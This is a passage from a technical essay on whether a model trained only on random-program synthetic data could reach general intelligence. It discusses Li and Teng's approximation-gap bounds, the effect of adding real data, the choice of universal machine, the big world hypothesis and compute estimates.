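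The true values of K could be much smaller, because a fairly short program might simulate a universe in which languages and bacteria appear. That program would still have to specify where to look and how each chance event turned out, and it would run too long for any practical time limit. In an actual training run, the weight of English therefore depends on programs that produce something like English fairly directly, which are long.

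Rarity on this scale would not stop an ideal predictor from learning the vocabulary above. Its total squared error is at most about 0.69K, or roughly 208,000 for that vocabulary, and a shelf of novels contains many millions of characters. The predictor would make its mistakes early and then predict the words accurately. The objection depends on what happens to a predictor that is only close to ideal.

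### What a small gap can hide

Li and Teng proved that a predictor with an approximation gap of η bits has a total squared error of at most

1.1 × (K + η × 2^K)

in an environment of complexity K. Without a gap, only the K remains, as in Solomonoff's guarantee. With one, the other term doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

They show how an error that large can arise from damaging an ideal predictor in one place. For example, an environment might print a particular string of 20 arbitrary bits, which has a probability of one in a million under the training distribution, and then print zeros for ever. After the string and a few zeros, the ideal predictor is almost certain that the next symbol is a zero. The damaged predictor treats each of the N symbols after this string as a coin flip, however many zeros have come before. All its other predictions match the ideal predictor's.

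The alterations hardly affect the training loss, because only one training sequence in a million reaches the altered predictions. Each alteration adds at most 1 bit to the loss on such a sequence, so N alterations raise the average loss by at most N/1,000,000 bits. With an approximation gap of a thousandth of a bit, N can be 1,000. In the environment itself, however, every sequence reaches the altered predictions. A thousand times in a row, the predictor gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 when it should give 1 to a zero and 0 to a one. Each of these predictions adds (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 500.

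In general, if the string has probability q, then N can be as large as η/q. The bound is tight if q is about as small as 2^−K, and Li and Teng found infinitely many environments where this holds. Their strings consist of m ones, a zero and then m arbitrary bits. The number of leading ones fixes the string's length, so no string in the set is the beginning of another, and a standard theorem then relates each string's probability to its complexity. There are 2^m possible endings and too few programs shorter than m bits to print them all, so for every m, at least one string has a complexity of m bits or more.

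If K is 100 bits and the gap is one millionth of a bit, the penalty term is 10^−6 × 2^100, or about 10^24. A predictor that made a million predictions a second could guess blindly for about 40 billion years. Real models can read only a limited input, which limits their total error too, but the penalty becomes a problem at much smaller values of K. With the same gap and an input of 4,096 symbols, a model could guess at nearly every symbol after the opening string once K reached about 32 bits, the length of a four-byte program. To reduce the penalty to 1 for a K of 100 bits, the gap would have to be about 10^−30 bits. The best networks have come within a few hundredths of a bit of the exact method on coins whose bias changes, which are a far simpler source of data than random programs.

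This is a contrived worst case. The damaged predictor fails to predict another zero after a thousand zeros, but only if one particular string came first. Ordinary training has no obvious way of producing such a fault. The theorem shows that low training loss alone can't guarantee good predictions in a given rare environment, but it is not evidence that trained networks fail like this.

The model seems more likely to fail because it never learns the abilities it would need. A network has limited capacity, and an ability that matters in only one sample in 10^30 would lower the training loss by almost nothing. Training is therefore unlikely to produce that ability, except as a by-product of learning something more common.

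### Near-perfect on average

Li and Teng also proved that the gap does very little harm on average. If the test environments come up as often as they did in training, a gap of η bits adds at most 0.69η to the squared error, so a gap of a millionth of a bit adds less than a millionth.

The ideal predictor's probability is always an average over the environments that fit the data so far. Suppose two equally likely environments remain, one with a 20 per cent chance of printing a 1 next and the other with an 80 per cent chance. The ideal prediction is 50 per cent, and its average squared distance from the two true values is 0.09. If a network predicts 60 per cent instead, the average becomes (0.4² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.10. The extra 0.01 equals the squared distance between the network's prediction and the ideal one, and this equality holds at every step of every sequence. A network close to the ideal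 on its training distribution therefore has an average error close to the ideal's.

A predictor can have a small average error and still make a huge error in an environment with very little weight. For example, an error of 10^24 in an environment with a weight of 10^−30 adds only a millionth to the average. But the predictor can't reach its worst case in every environment at once, because its weighted errors across all of them must add up to that same small average.

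This makes the problem hard to detect. A developer who tested a model on fresh random programs would find it close to perfect, and could keep testing for years without meeting an environment where it failed. Li and Teng suggest that a similar contrast explains why language models can have excellent benchmark averages and still do badly on rare tasks.

Training on a finite sample can also lead a developer to choose the worse predictor. Suppose the data come from a fair coin, and the developer must choose between a predictor that gives 1 a probability of zero and one that gives it a probability of one in four. If all ten training flips are 0, the first predictor has the lower training loss, but its log loss on the next 1 is infinite. Li and Teng bound the expected error using squared error instead, because it can't exceed 2 per symbol. They find that the part due to sampling shrinks exponentially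 as the number of training sequences grows. But the rate in their proof depends on the probability of the rarest possible sequence, so for long sequences the decline may not begin at any practical sample size.

### Protecting rare environments during training

Li and Teng explore changes to the training objective that would keep training synthetic-only. In one, the developer sorts the training environments into categories and minimises the excess loss in the category where it is highest. The average error in a category then depends on the gap within that category, however small its share of the data. The model doesn't need the category labels after training, but the developer has to know which categories matter and have programs to put in them. A category for environments like human language would be empty unless somebody wrote a generator for it.

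The other change is to penalise a power of each sequence's total log loss. In ordinary training, a sequence with a loss of 1,000 bits counts ten times as much as one with a loss of 100 bits. Squaring the losses makes it count a hundred times as much, so neglecting rare and difficult sequences adds more to the model's training loss. The penalty term in the bound then becomes the square root of η × 2^K, plus a small term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. With a K of 100 and a gap η of a millionth, the square root is about 10^12.

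Higher powers reduce the penalty further, since the fourth root of 10^24 is only a million. But η then measures a gap in the fourth power of the loss, and the fourth power of 1,000 is a trillion, so a gap of a millionth is much harder to achieve. These objectives could make a model's performance more even across its training environments. Neither would help much with a language whose weight is 2^−300,000, because nothing resembling the whole language would ever appear in the sample.

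### Adding a little real data

A developer who gives up the synthetic-only rule can avoid most of the problem. Suppose a share s of the training data comes from some target family, such as real documents, and the rest comes from random programs. Li and Teng compare the trained model with an ideal predictor for the target family alone. The model's average extra squared error on that family is at most

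0.69 × (√log₂(1/s) + √(η/s))².

This bound does not depend on K, so the family's rarity among random programs does not affect it. If s is 1 per cent and the gap is a millionth of a bit, log₂(1/s) is about 6.6 bits, η/s is one ten-thousandth, and the bound is about 4.6. The table gives the two quantities for other shares with the same gap. The last row uses the corresponding terms for a single environment that appears only as often as random programs produce it.

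| Share of target data | log₂(1/s) | η/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 3.3 bits | 0.00001 |
| 1 per cent | 6.6 bits | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 per cent | 13.3 bits | 0.01 |
| one in a million | 19.9 bits | 1 |
| none added, K = 100 | 100 bits | 10^24 |

The logarithm is roughly the extra loss the model incurs, once per sequence, while working out from the input that the sequence belongs to the target family and did not come from a random program. The ratio η/s is included because the whole gap could lie in the target data. It stays small as long as the share is much larger than the gap.

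Real data would also do little harm to what the model had learned from random programs. If random programs make up 99 per cent of the mixture, the corresponding penalty for them is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits. In an equal mixture, the penalty is 1 bit for each kind of data. Li and Teng apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning, where developers often keep some of the original data in the mixture so that the model doesn't forget it. They think it also supports adding random-program data to real datasets.

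The numbers assume a very small gap. The gap is measured over the whole mixture, so with a 1 per cent share of real documents, a gap of a millionth of a bit means that the model is already within a ten-thousandth of a bit of the ideal on those documents. No language model comes close to that. With the same share and a gap of 10 bits per document, η/s would be 1,000. That is still far smaller than 10 × 2^100, and it shrinks in proportion to the gap.

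A small share of a large training run can also be a lot of data. One per cent of 10 trillion tokens is 100 billion, about as much text as the largest model in the cellular-automaton experiments trained on. Those experiments used mostly text, so they don't test a mixture in which text is a small minority.

Under this theory, a developer who only wants a capable model therefore has little reason to exclude real data entirely. Cutting the share of real data from 10 per cent to 1 per cent adds about 3 bits to the logarithm, but cutting it to zero brings K and the exponential penalty back into the bound.

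### The choice of machine

A developer who isn't allowed to add real data can still choose the universal machine. Changing the machine alters each environment's K by at most a fixed number of bits, c. This has little effect on an ideal predictor with enough data, but for a model with an approximation gap, the bound depends exponentially on c.

Suppose a developer trains a model on one machine's programs and tests it on another's. Li and Teng show that the extra error is at most proportional to c + 4^c × η. The factor of 4^c arises because the difference in K can make an environment 2^c times more common under the other machine, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 can contribute another factor of 2^c. If the gap η is a millionth, 4^c × η is about 1 when the constant c is 10 bits, but about 10^24 when c is 50 bits. Fifty bits is about six characters of code, and an interpreter for one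 programming language written in another is usually much longer than that.

Sterkenburg notes that it matters whether the machine or the sequence is chosen first. If two machines are fixed, then as the sequence gets longer, the complexity per symbol becomes the same for both. But if the sequence is fixed first, one can choose a machine that gives it almost any complexity. For example, a universal machine could print *Hamlet* whenever its program begins with a 1, and run the remaining bits normally when it begins with a 0. The play would then have a K of 1 bit and make up half the training data.

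Sterkenburg also points out that every prediction method a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some universal machine. Even a chatbot trained on the web would count, for a machine that has the chatbot built in. So the claim that a model trained on random programs approximates Solomonoff induction is not very informative until someone specifies the machine.

The constant also limits how much a simple machine can reduce K. If describing a new machine takes c bits on the old one, the new machine can't reduce any environment's K by more than about c bits. Otherwise, a program on the old machine could describe the new machine and run the shorter program on it, for a total length below the old K, which is already the shortest possible. An instruction set that fits in 1,000 bits can therefore shorten the description of a 300,000-bit language by at most about 1,000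 bits. To make human language common, the machine would have to contain most of what makes human language complex.

A developer could build a machine whose random programs often print something like our world, but only by putting human knowledge of the world into it. The machine might have one-byte commands for an English dictionary, a physics engine with measured constants, and a library of popular software. Its data would be full of copied human records, which the strict question excludes, even though no example would be a recording in the ordinary sense. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used seven basic instructions, which have no such knowledge built in. Their skewed sampling, which preserves universality, made interesting programs 137 times more common, a gain of only about 7 bits.

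Ebtekar and colleagues argue that looking for a neutral machine is a mistake, because what counts as simple depends on what information is already available. The text of *Hamlet* takes many pages, but a person with an internet connection can retrieve it with a one-line command, and somebody who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". They call the available information a vantage point and give the universal machine access to all of it.

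They prove that if an ideal predictor with this access loses to a rival, the difference in total log loss is at most the number of bits of extra information about the data in the rival's code, plus a constant. They also prove that no small program can create such information, even with random numbers.

A model trained only on synthetic data starts with no information about our world. A model that has read human text could therefore achieve a lower loss, by up to as many bits as the text revealed about the data. An ideal predictor could learn the missing information by reading, incurring about one bit of loss for each missing bit. Li and Teng's bound allows each missing bit to double the error of an imperfect network. Whether this happens in practice depends on what the network learns from environments simpler than ours.

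### Networks that prefer simple functions

The worst case allows for a network that behaves strangely in rare situations, but real networks may not behave that way. Grau-Moya and colleagues left this question out of their theory because a network's own biases matter less when the data are unlimited. When data are limited, those biases help determine what the network does on inputs it has never seen.

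Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the point with a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18. It takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it takes 0 to 0. But the function that takes x to the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 also fits all three points, and it takes 0 to 9. The three points therefore don't determine the value at 0. Similarly, a network trained on random programs could fit its sample perfectly and still behave in any way on other inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that when such networks do well on unseen inputs, the synthetic data can't be the only reason, and the networks must have had a helpful bias before training.

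There is some evidence that neural networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. Sterkenburg summarises an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues (2025) gave networks random weights and recorded which yes-or-no functions they computed. The probability of a function fell by about half for each extra bit in its description. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related proof that many weight settings of a wide network compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute.

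*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) connects simplicity with weight decay, a standard technique that pushes a network's weights towards zero during training. The proof covers looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can carry out any computation, and it assumes that the weights can take only a fixed set of values. As functions become more complex, the smallest total weight that can compute a function approaches a constant times K/log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. A function with a K of a million bits needs roughly 50,000 weights of the smallest size. It needs fewer than a million because a weight's position in the network also carries information, and choosing one position out of many thousands takes many bits.

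If training favours simple functions, it should avoid the fault in Li and Teng's worst-case construction. The damaged predictor is an ideal predictor with an added exception that has to store an arbitrary string. Removing the exception simplifies the function and slightly reduces the training loss.

The results don't show that ordinary training has this bias in full. Musat's theorem applies only to the best possible weights, and training may not find them. Musat also found that random weights are a poor match for random programs in very large looped networks. Either the weights are almost never small overall, or the network almost never produces any output. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with a standard compression method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* objects that such methods detect statistical repetition but not short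 programs, so they would miss the short program that generates the digits of pi. Sterkenburg advises asking which kinds of data a network's particular bias suits, instead of treating that bias as an approximation of a universal one.

A more basic problem is that a network that is practical to train has to rely on shortcuts, and a preference for simplicity would lead it to the simplest ones that work on common programs. Those shortcuts could fail on human language even without a perverse exception. The bias towards simplicity therefore answers Li and Teng's worst case better than it answers the coverage objection as a whole.

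### Structure shared with simpler worlds

A rare environment may consist of common parts. Suppose a language contains 15,000 separate regularities of 20 bits each. The whole language has a K of 300,000 bits and will never turn up, but each regularity would turn up about once in a million programs. A model that had learned to pick up regularities of this size from its input could learn the language piece by piece. Bloem relies on a similar idea, that random computation contains structure also found in real tasks.

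Li and Teng's results support this to some extent. Their bound for a family of environments depends on the family's total weight, which can be far larger than the weight of any member. If environments with nested phrases made up a thousandth of the training distribution, a gap of a millionth of a bit would give terms of about 10 bits and a thousandth of a bit. But the bound applies to the average over the family, which weights each member in proportion to its weight in training, so short programs that print nested brackets would dominate the average and English would barely affect it.

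Experiments therefore have to determine how much the common parts help. The self-play models learned enough small regularities to predict web text better than chance, but no experiment tested whether a model could combine thousands of these regularities into something as complex as a language. That would probably take a very long input, but Li and Teng's finite-sample analysis covers only test sequences of the same length as the training sequences.

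## Facts about the world that no program supplies

A model could learn every regularity that random programs share with English and still not know that English speakers call a dog a "dog". Given enough time, it could work out mathematical facts, but it would have to learn the word "dog" from somebody who speaks English. Whether that matters depends on whether general intelligence requires such facts or only the ability to learn them.

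### What thinking can replace

The rules of noughts and crosses determine that two perfect players always draw. A computer can confirm this by listing all 255,168 possible games, so nobody has to watch one being played. Theorems follow from axioms in the same way, and good strategy in chess follows from the rules, although there are too many games to list.

A model needs observation when several answers fit everything it already knows. For example, the equations of physics contain a number, the fine-structure constant, that determines how strongly charged particles interact and has a measured value of about 1/137. The equations work equally well with 1/130 or 1/150, so a model could work out the chemistry of all three worlds without learning which one it was in. Physicists may one day find a theory that fixes the number, but they would still have to check that our world obeys it.

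Some results of evolution are also hard to derive from general principles. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in them, which causes a blind spot. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, work well too, but their fibres run behind the cells, so they have no blind spot. Optics can explain why both animals have lenses, but not why only one has a blind spot.

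Vocabulary is arbitrary. A model might predict that languages have short words for common things, but nothing about dogs favours "dog" over "chien" or "Hund". Prices are less arbitrary but just as hard to deduce. Yesterday's price of wheat depended on the weather in several countries and on what many thousands of people wanted and believed. If a trader's best theory leaves 1,000 prices equally likely, learning the actual price provides about 10 bits of information, and further thought won't improve the odds of guessing it.

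A few observations can sometimes replace a great many others. The boiling point of water follows in principle from quantum mechanics and some measured constants, so a model given those constants and enough compute could calculate it. Particle physics needs roughly two dozen measured numbers, which at 40 bits each come to about 1,000 bits, no more than a long sentence of text. Languages and histories can't be compressed like this, because they result from an enormous number of separate accidents.

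### Learning the facts later

The main reply in defence of synthetic-only training is that people are born without these facts too. A model could finish training without any of them and learn them later from its input. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines intelligence as adaptation and describes artificial general intelligence as an artificial scientist, which fits this reply. A scientist needs to know how to find out the result of an experiment but doesn't need to know the result in advance.

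Even Richard Sutton, who strongly objects to synthetic data, agrees with part of this. In a July 2026 talk reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (Hu, 2026), he described three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as features of this particular world. He thinks an agent should discover them while it runs, as an infant does, from its actions, observations and rewards.

One view in online discussions of AI safety is that synthetic training would produce an alien mind. Its competence might come from formal proofs, or from reinforcement learning in an invented world that demands careful reasoning. It would use human writing mainly to speak good English and predict what people will think, whereas a language model gets most of its competence from that writing. Such a mind might be less safe than a language model, though adding some natural data to its training might make it less alien.

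Forethought gives reasons to expect that an ability to learn would carry over to our world. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, though each game needed its own network. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for sound, images and controlling robots. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Evolution did not select for this transfer, but AI developers could test and select for it. For example, they could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then check whether it also works on World of Warcraft, accounting software and government computer systems.

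These examples are weaker evidence for synthetic-only training than they may seem. The savanna had the same gravity and solid objects that engineers deal with today, so our ancestors didn't have to move from an invented world to the real one. AlphaZero and the transformer are designs that people train afresh for each new kind of data, but a synthetic-only model with fixed weights can't be trained afresh on our world. It has to rely on a method of learning from input that it acquired in training. That method could be a general form of inference or a set of habits that suit only the training data. In the second case, the model could fail in our world much as a chess network fails at Go.

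### Whether skill needs practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that a learner can become generally capable in isolation. Reed argues against the idea that AI systems shut in a data centre could improve themselves until they surpassed people at everything, but most of the argument also applies to synthetic-only training.

Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they practise. The language model Claude can write persuasively about strategy in Dominion, a card game, without being much good at playing it. Reed says this is because training rewards advice that looks good rather than moves that win. The web has plenty of commentary on most kinds of work, such as negotiating or raising money for a company, but few records of the steps people took. Learning more from each example can't solve this if there are no relevant examples.

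Reed also doubts that simulation could supply them. An isolated system has to judge its progress by tests, and a test tends to become a worse measure once somebody optimises for it, which is Goodhart's law. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. Reed traces a further difficulty, about markets, to the economist Friedrich Hayek. How good a product is depends partly on the preferences and knowledge of millions of people, and some of that information doesn't exist until they decide whether to buy the product, so even an arbitrarily intelligent designer couldn't put it into a simulator beforehand.

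The point about markets is right, but it doesn't show that a model trained only on synthetic data would lack general intelligence. A new shopkeeper also doesn't know what customers will buy, and learns by opening the shop. Reed's case would be stronger if the model were also bad at learning such things, and Reed argues that it might be. Evolution produced good learners by testing them on a wide variety of real problems. Reed asks how developers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a similar variety.

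Forethought and Reed agree that AI needs real data to learn real jobs, but they have very different expectations of how long this will take. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras, which would yield about 300 years of experience in four months. It guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of becoming superhuman at AI research. Reed expects putting AI to work throughout the economy to be slow and expensive. Both expect the owners of data to have bargaining power. Forethought notes that AI vendors now win business customers by promising never to train on their data, but it thinks firms will eventually sell access to it or have a private copy of the AI trained for them.

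The factual disagreement is about whether developers can recognise a good learner using mostly artificial or digital tasks, and how much real experience that learner would then need. TabPFN supports both sides. It learned from artificial tables how to learn from real ones, which is the kind of transfer Forethought predicts. But its designers kept checking their generator against real tables, and Reed argues that developers need that kind of feedback. A more direct test would be to train many learners on invented tasks, rank them by how quickly they learned new invented tasks, and see whether the ranking held for real tasks such as bookkeeping or cooking.

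Forethought's plan isn't synthetic-only, because developers would start with AI trained on human writing and could check their methods on some real tasks. Developers who used only synthetic data would have fewer ways to notice that they were selecting for the wrong thing.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Khurram Javed have a more general reason for wanting agents to learn from the world. In 2024 they set out the big world hypothesis, which holds that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. According to a summary of an earlier talk by Javed from Amii, a Canadian AI institute, such an agent could not represent the best way to behave even with infinite data. It has to rely on approximations, and it should keep updating them because different ones suit different situations.

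Suppose an agent can store only one number, which it uses to predict tomorrow's temperature. In its world, every day is 20 degrees for half the year and 0 degrees for the other half. If the agent learns one number and keeps it, its predictions will be off by at least 10 degrees on average, however much data it learned from. If it replaces the number with the current temperature each day, it will be wrong only twice a year. A larger agent could store the calendar and never be wrong, but in a big enough world there would always be something else it had no room to store.

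Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, found a related effect in decision-makers with limited memory. When the world is very simple relative to their abilities, the best they can do is close to what an ideal Bayesian would achieve, but the gap widens as the world gets more complex. This is another reason for caution about the networks that matched exact Bayesian predictions for coins, because a coin is a very simple world.

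Sutton and Javed applied the hypothesis to synthetic data in a podcast interview in August 2026. Sequoia Capital's page for the interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, summarises their view that synthetic data is "a big mistake". According to The Next Web's report on the interview, Sutton's reasons include that "there's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds" and that any simulation of the physical world is microscopic compared with the world itself. Somebody also has to decide what data to generate, so synthetic data still depends on the human judgement that Sutton wants AI to do without.

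Sutton's remarks on minds and the physical world are good objections to any plan to train on a detailed simulation of our world. The case for random programs doesn't depend on such a simulation, because the programs only have to teach a model how to learn. The objection about human judgement applies strongly to TabPFN, whose designers chose what kinds of tables to generate, and less to random programs, where the main human choice is which universal machine to use. Sutton and Javed also have a commercial interest, since they recently founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

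### Agents inside their world

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the big world hypothesis. Earlier researchers had imposed limits on an agent's memory or computing power, whereas this paper treats the agent as part of its environment, like a pattern of cells in the Game of Life. The agent occupies a finite part of an infinite grid, so the world stays bigger than the agent however large the agent becomes. If its internal state consists of 100 cells, each on or off, it has at most 2^100 internal states, and it cannot produce some sequences of behaviour.

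They measure an agent's ability to keep adapting with a quantity they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour given past behaviour),

where behaviour includes both what the agent observes and what it does. An agent that sees and does the same thing forever scores about zero, because its future is simple to begin with. An agent whose behaviour is pure noise also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. Now suppose that an agent's next month would take a million bits to describe from scratch but only 50,000 bits given its past. Its interactivity is 950,000 bits. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits how high its interactivity can be.

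No program can compute K, so their practical version uses prediction errors. It compares a predictor frozen at the present moment with one that keeps learning, and the agent's score is how much larger the frozen predictor's errors are. They prove that an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could have.

This result doesn't rule out general intelligence in a model with fixed weights, because it depends largely on how the score is defined. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. The theorem therefore shows that fixed weights are bad for an agent whose goal is to keep learning new predictions. They may still suit an agent with a different goal, such as keeping accounts, especially if it can adapt through its input. Lewandowski and colleagues also describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as a speculative thesis.

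Their experiment used no outside data. The agent observed only its own actions and had to choose ones that a predictor could predict if it kept learning but not if it was frozen. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear design failed, and their actions had no predictable pattern. Deep linear networks kept adapting and produced a slowly changing wave, and larger ones scored higher. A synthetic task can therefore test whether a learner keeps adapting. But linear networks are too simple to learn most of what people learn, and the more capable nonlinear networks failed.

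### How much a model could take in

For some subjects, a synthetic-only model would need just a modest amount of input. The earlier estimate of 300,000 bits for the forms of 20,000 words is less than 40 kilobytes, or about 15 pages of text. An ideal learner could learn these forms from little more than a list of the words, though it would need much more text to learn what they mean.

Learning a profession takes far more input. Suppose a trainee spends four years, or about 8,000 working hours, learning a job, and a written record of what the trainee sees, hears and does takes 10,000 tokens an hour. The whole record would be 80 million tokens. Since 2024, some commercial models have accepted inputs of a million tokens, which would hold two and a half working weeks of the record. Video would reach that limit much faster.

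The model could keep notes and reread only the relevant ones. That would work well for facts such as prices, but less well for skills that depend on keeping many things in mind at once. For example, a person who has to look up every French word can slowly translate a letter but can't follow a conversation.

Longer inputs are possible, and Forethought expects learning from the input to improve a great deal. It thinks models already learn from their input more efficiently and flexibly than by training from scratch, and future models might store their own "thoughts" in the input instead of words. But a model also has to learn how to use a long input. Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers failed on sequences only four times as long as those they were trained on. To learn a profession from 80 million tokens, a model would probably need to train on synthetic sequences of similar length, with patterns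 that take millions of tokens to work out.

The recordings Forethought proposes would be longer still. If 1,000 people each recorded about 650 working hours, they would produce 6.5 billion tokens for each job at the same rate. Developers would almost certainly use that much data to update the model's weights, which would break the synthetic-only rule.

Sutton wants the weights to keep changing throughout an agent's life. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he considers reliable continual learning the big unsolved prerequisite, because today's networks often overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. On the podcast, Sutton called this problem "totally curable". Even if he is right, such an agent would break the rule too. Synthetic training might still have taught it most of what it needed in order to learn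 quickly, but its success would not show that a model trained only on synthetic data could reach general intelligence.

### Whether years of input still count as a yes

People take about 20 years to become competent adults, so needing years of input doesn't by itself show a lack of intelligence. But a model that could only match a newborn would be a disappointing example of general intelligence. A fairer test would give the model one long introduction to our world, as every adult has had, and then measure whether it learns new tasks about as quickly as an adult does. If the model passed with its weights fixed during both the introduction and the tasks, it would be reasonable to conclude that a model trained only on synthetic data can reach general intelligence.

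The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that a complete definition of general intelligence has to include solving problems in the physical world, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. A synthetic-only model would probably fail this test at the end of its training, since it would never have encountered a car or a piece of string. It might pass after the long introduction, if it could connect what it read and saw to the movements of a robot's hands.

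The introduction's length would depend on the kind of input. A computer could read 20 years of written records in much less than 20 years, but practice can't always be sped up, because bread takes as long to rise for a robot as for a person. A thousand robots could bake at once and pool their results, but they would still have to wait for one batch to finish before using its lessons in the next. If a person needs ten attempts to bake a decent loaf and the model needs 10,000, the model doesn't learn this task as well as a capable person does, even if it eventually bakes better bread.

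## How much compute it would take

Developers measure a training run in operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and 10^26 operations is a reasonable round figure for training one leading model today. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations each for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that count includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A commenter there points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

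### Searching through every program

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, however much compute it has. Theorists have designed computable substitutes, and their running times show how much compute it takes to search through programs without knowing which ones are likely to work.

One substitute is Levin search, which Leonid Levin devised in the 1970s for problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but checking a suggested pair only requires multiplying them. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two methods. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search extends this to all possible programs. It gives each program of l bits a 2^−l share of the computer's time and checks its output.

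Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that if some program of l bits can solve the problem, the search takes at most 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its answer. If both steps took one second in total for a 100-bit program, the search could take up to 2^100 seconds, or about 4 × 10^22 years.

Hutter's algorithm replaces the factor of 2^l with a factor of 5. It searches all possible proofs for ones showing that a program solves the problem within some time limit. Meanwhile, it spends 80 per cent of its time running the program with the best limit found so far. On large enough problems, it therefore takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program anyone could prove correct. But it has to find the proof first, and the search time doubles with each extra bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits,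 equivalent to about 125 characters of text, the search would take more than 10^300 steps.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, a computable version of the ideal agent AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of up to l bits that need at most t steps to choose an action. During setup, it searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate the reward they will get. Before each action, it runs all the programs with such a proof and follows the one with the highest reward estimate. Each action takes about 2^l × t steps. If l is 1,000 bits, that is more than 10^301 steps for every step the best program would need. Setup takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually longer than the program.

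The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, changes which programs count as likely. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version that gives a sequence x the weight

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x) over all programs p whose output starts with x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time therefore costs it as much weight as adding one bit to its length. All the sequences that no program can print within a million steps share at most a millionth of the total probability.

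This makes the prior computable but less accurate. Filan and colleagues prove that it can still learn any sequence that a reasonably fast program prints, though the number of errors may grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length, whereas the errors of Solomonoff's predictor stay below a fixed limit. The prior does worse on slow sources, because a program that simulates a universe for 10^60 steps loses about 200 bits of weight. A short description of our world in terms of its physics would therefore get very little weight. Computing the prior is also impractical, since the known method's running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the data.

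Neural networks avoid much of this computation. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time and never tries every possible program, so the factor of 2^l does not apply to all learning.

A network can still run out of time when it makes a prediction, because simulating s steps of a program may take it about s sequential steps unless it finds a shortcut. Adding 2 a thousand times has an obvious shortcut, multiplication. Nobody knows a shortcut for hashing a file with SHA-256, then hashing the result, and so on a thousand times. Extra chips don't help, because no step can start until the previous one has finished.

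### How many programs a budget covers

Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations to run random programs and stops each one after 1,000 steps, the limit that Grau-Moya and colleagues used. If each step takes one operation, the developer can run 10^23 programs. A particular 76-bit program comes up once in 2^76 draws, or about 7.6 × 10^22, so the developer should expect to generate it about once. A sampler that made the target program 137 times more likely would raise the length within reach by 7 bits, to 83. In a language with seven instructions, an 83-bit program is about 30 instructions long.

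The developer could allow each program more time, but could then run fewer of them. Since 10^26 is about 2^86, a program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time can't exceed about 86. Raising the limit from a thousand steps to a million would shorten the longest program the developer could expect to encounter by 10 bits. Doubling the compute budget would lengthen it by only one bit.

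The estimate is generous because it leaves out training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each symbol. A network with a billion parameters would therefore need about 1.5 × 10^12 operations to train on one output of 256 symbols, more than a billion times as many as running the program took. The compute budget would then cover only about 6.5 × 10^13 programs, enough for a given 46-bit program to appear about once. The network would probably learn nothing about that program from a single appearance.

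In another way the estimate is much too pessimistic, because a learner generalises. There are nearly 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a child learns to multiply any of them from a few dozen examples and an explanation. The number of programs in the training data limits what a model could memorise, but not what it could work out from its input. Nobody knows how to calculate how many programs a network needs to train on before it becomes good at working things out.

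Measured trends give a rough alternative estimate. Cowsik and colleagues' formula for self-play describes how the loss on web text falls towards a floor as compute grows. By the same rule of thumb, their largest training runs used at most about 5 × 10^18 operations, not counting the generator. If the curve held up to 10^26 operations, the extra compute would remove about seven eighths of the loss that remained above the floor. That would be a large improvement, but the estimate extends the curve over a 20-million-fold increase in compute. The formula also can't be used to predict whether a model at the floor would be intelligent.

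### What evolution spent

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without human data. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation evolution used, as one of several guides to how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system. The median estimate was about 10^41 operations.

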